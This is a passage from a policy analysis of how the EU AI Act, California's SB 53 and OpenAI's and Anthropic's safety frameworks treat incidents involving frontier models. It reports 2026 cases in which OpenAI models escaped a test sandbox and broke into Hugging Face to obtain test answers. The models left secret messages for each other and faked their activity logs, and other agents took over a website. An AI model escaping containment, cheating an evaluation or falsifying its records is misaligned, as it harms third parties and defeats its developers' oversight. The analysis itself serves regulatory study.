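| Already on sale in the EU | Covered, and the duty to assess its risks continues during further tests |
| On its way to release | Disputed: Article 2(8) exempts the testing, but the Commission says duties start with pre-training |
| Never released, but EU staff use it for their work | Covered on Pistillo's reading, unless the exception for internal processes applies |
| Built and used only for a scientific experiment | Exempt |

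The Council's 2022 draft exempted "any research and development activity" on AI systems, with no time limit. Under that wording, a company could have claimed the exemption even for tests of a model it was already selling. The final text is stricter because it follows Parliament in ending the exemption when the model reaches the market or enters service.

Parliament's text was stricter than the Act on models that never leave the company. It required a foundation model to comply before its provider made it available on the market *or put it into service*, which included the provider's own use. The final Act's scope mentions only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Under Parliament's wording, the Commission would not need to rely on Recital 97 to apply the rules to an internal model that staff in the EU were using. It would still have to show that the model was in use and not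 merely being tested.

The Commission may be able to avoid part of the dispute. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg's sources, reports that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. An investigation on that basis could examine how a company contains and monitors its models, including those it already sells in Europe. But if the failure concerned only an unreleased model, the company could still raise the exemption in court.

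Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a practical limit even if the Commission wins. A provider told to restrict a model can answer that it has already shut the model down and now uses another, so Pandit would prefer regulators to specify safeguards for future tests, such as cutting off internet access until the provider has fixed the problem. According to Soares, the Commission has already said that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on an incident in May, when its models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages. The Commission evidently regards at least some accidents during testing as reportable, but no court has yet ruled on that view.

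## California's definition of a reportable AI incident

The EU's dispute over the hacks of summer 2026 is about whether the AI Act covers models that a company is still testing. California's SB 53 clearly covers such models, but a state official said that OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. Two of the four categories of reportable incident in the bill's July 2025 version required no harm, but only one does in the version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September.

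### The vetoed bill and "critical harm"

State senator Scott Wiener's first attempt at such a law was SB 1047, in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its central hazard category was "critical harm", which meant:

- mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, either from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model commits with little human oversight
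- other harms of comparable gravity.

Developers would have had to take reasonable measures against critical harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors, and report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the state attorney general within 72 hours. The term covered any event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The risk might rise, for instance, because a model acted without a user's request, somebody stole its weights (its trained parameters), or the controls on it failed badly.

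Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of those large models. Both objections concerned the bill's scope rather than its definition of an incident. Newsom then asked a group of experts for a report, in which they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener based SB 53 on that report.

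### From July to September 2025

SB 53 became stricter before it became looser, as two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (July and September 2025) show. At a hearing on 16 July, Wiener agreed to amendments that added audits, a fifth kind of incident and penalties of up to $10 million. Amendments on 5 September removed all three and narrowed much else "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's September analysis.

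| Point | July 2025 | Enacted text | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's safety document | "Safety and security protocol" | "Frontier AI framework" | Renaming, along with changes to the duties |
| Deaths or serious injuries that make a risk "catastrophic" | More than 100 on 8 July, more than 50 from 16 July | More than 50 | Threshold shift, stricter |
| Cyberattacks that count | Those a model can "conduct or assist in" | Those it carries out with "no meaningful human oversight" | Narrowing |
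| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident | Narrowing |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Published online | Summaries go to the state in confidence | Relocation |
| Yearly revenue at which the strictest duties begin | $100 million from 16 July | $500 million | Threshold shift, looser |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million from 16 July | $1 million | Looser for the worst offenders |
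| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030, from the 16 July text | None | Removed |

The drafters narrowed the category when they merged "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", as the cyberattack row shows. Suppose criminals direct a model step by step in an attack that does $2 billion of damage to hospital computers. The July text covered this because the model assisted in the attack. The enacted text probably does not, because people supervised the model throughout.

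Lowering the casualty threshold from 100 to 50, by contrast, broadened the definition. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) dates the change to 5 September, but it already appears in the marked-up bill in the July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, had told Wiener that 100 "seems like a lot".

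The lower threshold affects few incidents. If a model helps somebody release a chemical weapon and 70 people are badly injured, the incident is reportable under the new threshold but not the old one. If the developer loses control of a model, a single injury makes the incident reportable under either.

The enacted law also has a lower maximum penalty than the July amendments for the worst violations, but a higher one for harmless mistakes. The amendments reserved a $10 million maximum for a company that knowingly broke the law more than once and created a serious danger. For a harmless mistake, such as a late report, the limit was $10,000, and a company had 30 days to correct its first one. The enacted law bases all penalties on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million, and has no grace period. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups complained about the higher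 limit for harmless mistakes.

It is hard to tell who asked for which edit. Wiener's office told San Francisco Public Press that it was unable to say who had been involved in individual line edits. His communications director told the publication that the September changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked to TechNet, a trade group. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the governor's office helped shape the final amendments.

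### Published frameworks become binding

Renaming the safety document changed little by itself, since both versions define it as a company's documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. Two other edits to the same passage matter more. The July bill would have required a developer to describe its protocol "in specific detail", while the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. But the July bill would have required developers only to write, implement and publish the document, and the enacted law also requires them to "comply with" it.

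Those two words made voluntary promises legally binding. A large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million. Anthropic supported the bill partly for this reason, arguing that competition could otherwise tempt companies to weaken their safety programmes.

The rule is only as strict as the promises a company makes in its own framework. A company that promises "appropriate measures" is much less likely to be caught breaking its promise than one that commits to a particular test before every release. A company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The rule has already prompted a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

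### Four kinds of incident

A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The July bill had the same deadline but required the reports to go to the attorney general.

| Category | Bill of 8 July 2025 | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | The same, but only if it "results in death or bodily injury" |
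| Catastrophe | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | The same words, with the narrower definition of "catastrophic risk" |
| Loss of control | If "causing death, bodily injury, or damage to rights in money or property" | If "causing death or bodily injury" |
| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques" to get round its developer's controls, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" | The same, but only "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" |

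The fifth category covered a model reaching one of its developer's own danger thresholds for the first time. The July amendments added it, and the September amendments removed it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had crossed such a threshold for cyberattacks, which would have been reportable under the July text. The state could learn this from the announcement, but a less open company could have disclosed nothing.

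The biggest loss is in the first row. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, another sponsor, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. If criminals steal a model's weights, the July text requires a report within 15 days, but under the enacted text the company need not report the theft until somebody is hurt, when a warning is of little use. The law's 24-hour rule for imminent danger to life applies only to events that are already critical safety incidents.

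The list was arguably too broad. "Unauthorized access" could have included an employee opening the wrong file, and the July wording set no minimum for financial damage, so a coding agent that mistakenly deleted one customer's records might have counted. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, complained in July that companies could face investigation over what a model "might enable rather than what it has demonstrably done". But a minimum loss of, say, $100,000 would have excluded the trivial cases without making the state wait for an injury.

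### Did the Hugging Face break-in count?

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the event "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) quotes him in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the news site Mission Local.

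*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had gone through the four categories in July and found it less certain whether the incident had to be reported. Three of the categories are easy to rule out. No one was injured, so neither the weights category nor the loss-of-control category applies, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold in the third. The fourth category, deception, applies only if all three of its conditions hold.

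The models got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but whether they deceived the company was unclear at first. Arnold and Llerena note that the models may simply have used every means available, and that public accounts did not yet show whether they had tried to hide what they did. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported some of the missing evidence. According to Mission Local, the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow spoke before these findings came out, and they make deception much easier to argue than it was then.

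Sources disagree about whether the law's exception for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes this kind of test. On this reading, a company that switches off a model's safety filters and tells it to hack has set up a test where such behaviour is expected. Arnold and Llerena reply that the test was meant to elicit hacking on a set task in a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which refers to deceiving the developer.

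The last condition, a "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the incident far from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage, and point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase its potential for harm. The state could have answered that the models did two of the things in the law's definition of catastrophic risk by evading their developer's control and carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. Only the scale of the harm fell short of the definition. Snow's conclusion was therefore defensible, but the law's wording did not require it.

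### The test with the July wording

| Category | Enacted text | Bill of 8 July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No, because there was no injury | Probably not, since there is no sign that OpenAI's weights were taken or altered |
| Catastrophe | No | No |
| Loss of control | No, because there was no injury | Probably yes |
| Deception | Disputed | Probably yes, given the faked logs |

Under the July wording, Hugging Face's costs and compromised data would probably have been enough to make the loss of control reportable. OpenAI could have argued about what "loss of control" means, which neither version defines, or whether the cost of cleaning up after a breach is damage to property. But to avoid reporting, it would also have had to win the argument about deception, and the July wording on deception had no condition about catastrophic risk.

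The missing report made little practical difference for this hack. The July bill required only the date, the reason the event qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The enacted law also requires companies to say whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. OpenAI's public account already contained more detail than either version requires. The wording matters more for incidents that companies do not announce. Mission Local reports that in September 2026 Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident that May, in which agents had taken over a German website. If OpenAI knew of it at the time, the July wording would probably have required a report before the Hugging Face break-in. The state might then have asked how the company was containing its agents.

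Where companies have no duty to report, the state depends on voluntary disclosure and leaks. The September amendments also made leaks less likely. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes that removed protection from contractors, including outside testers, and from employees whose work does not involve assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents.

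OpenAI can still be investigated over the hack even though it falls outside the definition, and Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an inquiry. Bonta could also use the rule that companies' published frameworks must cover the risks of models used internally, including models that get round oversight. If OpenAI promised a form of containment and did not provide it, that could be a violation even though the hack was not reportable. Little is known about whether companies are keeping such promises. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

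### A bill the governor would sign

Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack. It probably would have, because the models acted on their own and OpenAI's controls failed, both of which the bill listed. But the bill also required that an incident "demonstrably" increase the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made an argument similar to the one it can make about catastrophic risk under SB 53. SB 1047's requirements for audits and safeguards might have mattered more than its reporting rule, since they could have exposed weak containment before anything escaped.

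SB 1047 was not a real alternative to SB 53 after Newsom vetoed it. Wiener defends SB 53 on this ground, telling KQED that the aim was a bill that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he [Newsom] would sign". Newsom's office adds that the law "was designed to be updated".

The defence is persuasive for the law as a whole, which created binding frameworks and some duty to report. A second veto would have prevented both. The defence is weaker for individual changes in wording, because nothing public shows that Newsom would have vetoed the bill for covering theft of model weights or damage to property, and he did not object to reporting in his 2024 veto message. But his office took part in the late negotiations in private, so it may have insisted on these edits.

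### Attempts to widen the definition

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined these incidents as "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

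This would clearly cover the Hugging Face break-in, without requiring an injury. It would not cover the theft of a developer's own weights. It might not cover another OpenAI model that escaped its test environment that summer and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, because posting there doesn't necessarily involve breaking anyone's security.

In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, warning that the cost of such monitoring could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. This is a fair concern about rules that spread to more companies, but it has less force while the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which few small companies can afford.

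The request came ten days before the end of the legislative session, and there is no sign that legislators acted on it. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

State officials cannot easily fix this themselves. The law asks the Department of Technology to recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "incident". Arnold and Llerena propose letting regulators refine the reporting rules and requiring reports of events that reveal unexpected abilities or safety failures, even if nobody has been hurt.

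New York and Illinois have copied California's wording in their own laws on the largest models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with SB 53, and Arnold and Llerena found that all three define a critical safety incident identically. The bill New York's legislature first passed in 2025 was broader. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", including the theft or escape of a model, even if no harm had yet occurred. Companies now have one set of categories to learn, but a stolen model that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside all three laws.

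## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI wrote its safety framework well before SB 53 made such documents legally binding. The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), is dated 18 December. In a February 2025 progress report, OpenAI (2025) said it was refining the risk thresholds and safeguards. The resulting version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April.

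The procedure is much the same in both versions. Staff test a model for dangerous capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides. The board can reverse the decision, but nobody outside the company can.

The 2023 version also assigned a "Preparedness team" to run the tests and write a monthly report. The 2025 version assigns no duties to a team of that name. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported the team's disbandment in July 2026, but that OpenAI says the team still exists. Disbanding the team would not violate the 2025 version, though under the 2023 version it would have left no one assigned to the tests and reports.

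### From four levels to two

In 2023 OpenAI planned to score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four categories, once before adding safeguards ("pre-mitigation") and once after ("post-mitigation"). A model could go on sale only if its post-mitigation score was medium or lower.

The 2025 version keeps only two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability opens an unprecedented route. "Severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

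The release limit in OpenAI's old framework applied to a model's risk score after safeguards, so a highly capable model with good protections could be released under either the old version or the new one. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, made the change sound larger than it was by reporting that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above medium risk and would now consider releasing high-risk models.

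OpenAI made a bigger change to how it decides whether safeguards are good enough. In 2023 it planned to rerun the capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. In the 2025 changelog, OpenAI calls that approach flawed and replaces it with a review of each safeguard. Suppose a skilled user can trick a model into helping with an attack, but a monitoring system bans the user within minutes. Rerunning the tests would still give a high score, whereas the newer method takes the monitoring into account.

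That is a fair reason for the change, but the change also removed a fixed limit. The changelog states that OpenAI dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is an odd description given that "medium" had been the ceiling for release. A critical commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the new High standard "super vague" because it did not specify how much assurance would be enough.

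The categories changed as follows:

| Category in 2023 | Place in 2025 | Kind of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Threshold shift, stricter | Critical now requires attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", not "all software projects" |
| Chemical and biological | Tracked | Threshold shift, looser | Helping anyone at all make a known weapon drops from Critical to High |
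| Nuclear and radiological | Research list | Relocation | No thresholds; OpenAI consults the US government |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework | Relocation | Usage rules and monitoring instead of tests before release |
| Autonomy: AI research | Tracked, as "AI Self-improvement" | Renaming and threshold shift, looser | Both levels now require a much larger effect on research |
| Autonomy: surviving and copying itself | Research list | Relocation | No thresholds while OpenAI studies the risk |
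| Autonomy: long tasks without human direction | Research list, as "Long-range Autonomy" | Relocation | The same |

The changelog does not mention the cybersecurity edit, although the edit made the highest level easier to reach. Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the first version's Critical thresholds seemed too high.

OpenAI raised the threshold for critical self-improvement between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 a model counted as critical if it could do AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double the efficiency of computation. Under the 2025 text it has to be a superhuman research scientist, or to sustain progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. OpenAI also weakened the requirements at the High level, which is below critical. A high autonomy score used to block release until safeguards brought it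 down, while High self-improvement now requires only stronger security.

OpenAI moved nuclear risk off its main list of hazard categories because it could not measure the risk. The company explained that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that fissile material is hard to obtain. It also expected nuclear risks to be substantially more severe than radiological ones, so a category can leave the main list while the company still considers it extremely dangerous.

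### Persuasion

Under the 2023 scale, a model reached high risk if it was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", and critical risk if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. In 2025 OpenAI introduced five criteria for the categories it tracks:

- Plausible: there is a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests can follow the capability closely.
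- Severe: the harm reaches the level defined above.
- Net new: nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing can prevent it.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not fit these criteria, citing its definition of severe harm, and argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the replacements: limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

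Goldman and Kahn reported mixed reactions to the downgrade of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded a group that fights AI-manipulated media, thought it was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a Brookings fellow, said the downgrade ignored context, since persuasion can be especially dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. An unnamed safety researcher at another organisation defended it, saying persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

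The defence has some force. A propaganda campaign that swings an election may kill nobody, and it works over months. But OpenAI did not apply the criteria very evenly. Faster AI research does not directly kill anyone either, and OpenAI kept it partly because it could have "hard-to-predict severely harmful consequences". OpenAI had also managed to score models for persuasion. Its *o3-mini system card* rated that model medium, one level below the point at which it would have needed stronger safeguards for release.

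Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about risks losing priority just as models approach them. It is hard to know whether any later model would have crossed the old threshold, because OpenAI stopped making the assessment that would show it.

Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It set a capability threshold for models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The two companies had looked at much the same evidence, so neither choice followed from the evidence alone.

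Regulation has since brought the category back at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet legal duties, lists "harmful manipulation" beside cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, the same four risks as the EU's Code of Practice. It has tables of risk tiers for the other three but none for manipulation, so a model cannot reach a higher tier of manipulation risk, however persuasive it becomes. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release.

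### What happens at Critical

The two versions describe the duty to stop development quite differently.

| Point | December 2023 | April 2025, cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| When the duty begins | When a model reaches critical risk before safeguards, or OpenAI forecasts that it will | When a model reaches Critical capability; models forecast to reach it need additional safeguards |
| What must stop | OpenAI will "only continue with capabilities-enhancing development if we can reasonably assure ourselves" that it is safe | "halt further development" |
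| Exception | The rule "should not preclude safety-enhancing development" | None stated |
| When work may resume | When safeguards bring the risk "back at most to 'high' level" | When OpenAI has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard" |
| Release | Only at medium risk or lower after safeguards | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |

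The 2025 wording, "halt", is blunter, but it may let OpenAI resume development sooner. The 2023 text required working safeguards to be in place. The 2025 entry requires OpenAI only to have *specified* them, which a team could do on paper in a week. Another passage in the 2025 version requires safeguards that reduce the risk during development, so OpenAI could not write a standard and ignore it. Still, the 2023 version gave a clearer test for restarting work.

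The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that this signals that none of the company's safety promises are "carved in stone". To use the clause, OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

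### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law with* that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are protections in case the model deceives its developers or sabotages their work. If the accusation is true, OpenAI broke its own framework and possibly SB 53.

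The dispute is about one line in the framework's table. One of the four items in the safeguards column for High cyber capability is "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment ... for large-scale internal deployment". That line has no condition about autonomy, but the neighbouring risk column describes models that could get round OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability".

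OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) calls the wording "ambiguous". OpenAI says it meant to require these safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The company had no evidence that the model could do this. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

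OpenAI's reading has some basis. The risk column gives the safeguards' purpose, and a model that cannot act alone for long is unlikely to break out and sabotage anything. The framework's list of research categories also calls for a misalignment report when a model combines long-range autonomy with any High capability.

The Midas Project's reading, however, fits the rest of the document better. An appendix lists the ways OpenAI can show that its misalignment safeguards are adequate, and the first is "Lack of Autonomous Capability". A model can therefore satisfy the requirement if tests show that it lacks autonomy. If models without autonomy were exempt from the start, this entry would have little purpose for cybersecurity.

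On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy, while on OpenAI's reading it could proceed until somebody found that the model had it. OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for a formal safeguards report. It was more cautious about cyber capability in the same document, rating the model High because it could not rule that level out.

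The evidence on autonomy was mixed. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage operations.

This dispute could not have arisen under the 2023 version, which required evidence of alignment only for critical risk. But OpenAI might have had trouble meeting a different requirement, to show that safeguards reduced the cyber risk to medium even in the worst known case, because British government testers needed only about ten hours to find a general way around the model's protections. OpenAI could have argued that monitoring and identity checks would limit the damage, or restricted the model to trusted users, which the 2023 text expressly allowed.

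The California attorney general's office told Nolan it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding against OpenAI over this model is known. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a later account from the Midas Project, Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model ships.

In May 2026 OpenAI named the Frontier Governance Framework its official framework under California's law. That document copies the High and Critical cyber triggers almost word for word as its second and third tiers, but does not attach the misalignment clause or the duty to halt development to them. Its general rule on safeguards bars deployment if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. A prosecutor could use that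 statement to argue that both documents count, but the stricter promises are now in the one OpenAI has not designated for legal compliance.

### Did an earlier model reach Critical?

The argument about autonomy resumed after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the models had clearly acted autonomously for long enough to require the missing safeguards. If so, OpenAI's narrower reading of its clause would no longer help it on autonomy, though it could still argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment".

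OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged a similar gap in the company's monitoring, which had concentrated on internal deployments and the main training runs and did not cover some other runs in which models used tools.

Johnston and Calvin also thought the models had reached Critical, which would have required a halt. Johnston conceded that the wording left room for dispute. One way to reach Critical is to create working attacks "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were serious enough. OpenAI did not directly say at the time whether the models had reached Critical, but it later said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High.

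### The pause on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development that had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra was the first model to receive the rating.

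OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different lengths of time:

- It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This pause followed the Hugging Face incident and included some training for Astra.
- It also stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume.
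- From 7 August it paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements. A "significant number" of these tasks were still on hold on 18 August.
- It held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for more than two weeks. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused, after putting new safety and security requirements in place.
- Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

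Other training and testing continued on a smaller scale. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the plan as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required. But the framework used the word "halt" for a Critical model.

OpenAI could argue that it had not formally rated Astra Critical until 1 September, although in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High on the same "cannot rule out" evidence. It could also argue that it began defining stricter controls in August, which might count as having "specified" a Critical standard. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because the 2025 framework gives detailed examples of safeguards only for High.

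The company approved Astra for release on the ground that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It gave several reasons:

- Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of attempts to trick it into cyber abuse, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 percent of cases when its production safeguards were off. Astra never did.
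- New monitoring could stop unauthorised actions automatically, both inside the company and in customers' use.
- Only a small group of testers would have access to the most advanced cyber functions at first.

These results are evidence of a real improvement over Sol, but OpenAI designed the tests and decided what result was good enough. The tests on forbidden targets are also narrow, and a model that avoids one kind of bait might still break rules in an unfamiliar setting.

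### What the 2023 rule would have required

Astra might not have counted as critical under the 2023 wording. One route to that level required attacks "across all software projects", and flaws in one browser and one operating system fall well short of that. The second route, which was the same in both versions, was planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. OpenAI's summary of its finding describes the first route and does not make clear whether Astra also met the second. If it did not, the 2023 rule would have allowed development to continue without a pause.

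If OpenAI had still rated Astra critical, it would have faced stricter limits in some respects. It could have continued safety research, but it could not have trained Astra to be more capable until safeguards had reduced the risk to high. Before restarting the large run on 28 August, it would have needed evidence of that reduction and "dependable evidence" that Astra would not start critical-level attacks without explicit instructions. The tests on forbidden targets would have helped with the second condition.

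Release would have been harder to justify. Astra's risk after safeguards would have had to be medium or lower, and medium is roughly the risk of a model that makes a skilled attacker faster. But 8.5 percent of the requests in the abuse tests got past the model's own refusals, and an attacker can try many times. OpenAI would probably have had to show that its other protections stopped nearly all of those attempts, or keep the model to trusted users. The limits on advanced cyber functions would have partly met that requirement.

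The 2023 rule might also have applied earlier. In one of its worked examples, staff expect a model to reach critical cyber risk within six months, so training stops until safeguards are in place. In 2026 OpenAI announced its concern after evaluations "over the past few days", and it mentioned no earlier forecast for Astra in its August statements. The 2025 text also requires additional safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical, so better forecasting would have mattered under either version.

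### The promised rewrite

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In February 2026 it promised to make the misalignment clause more explicit in future versions. Astra reached Critical before either change appeared.

On 18 August OpenAI said that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the rewrite was under way and that most of the existing document dated back to 2023. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November, describes how the company contains and monitors its models from research to release, but OpenAI does not present it as a new version of the framework. The company does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026, so the misalignment clause remains as it was when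 GPT-5.3-Codex was released.

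## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, while OpenAI has rewritten its framework once. The February 2026 revision turned some of Anthropic's promises into recommendations for the whole industry.

The policy is voluntary, and Anthropic's own officers enforce it. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. They report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet laws such as SB 53, so breaking the Responsible Scaling Policy is not clearly illegal.

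The changelog in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists these changes, among others:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Safety levels describe safeguards only, no longer models; new threshold for AI research; less frequent testing |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
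| 2.2 | May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer AI research threshold; statement that Anthropic may pause even where the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Trust may request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the threshold on novel weapons |
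| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report |

### From labels for models to labels for safeguards

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. In version 1.0 of the policy, a level described both a model and the safeguards it needed. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed some ability to act on their own.

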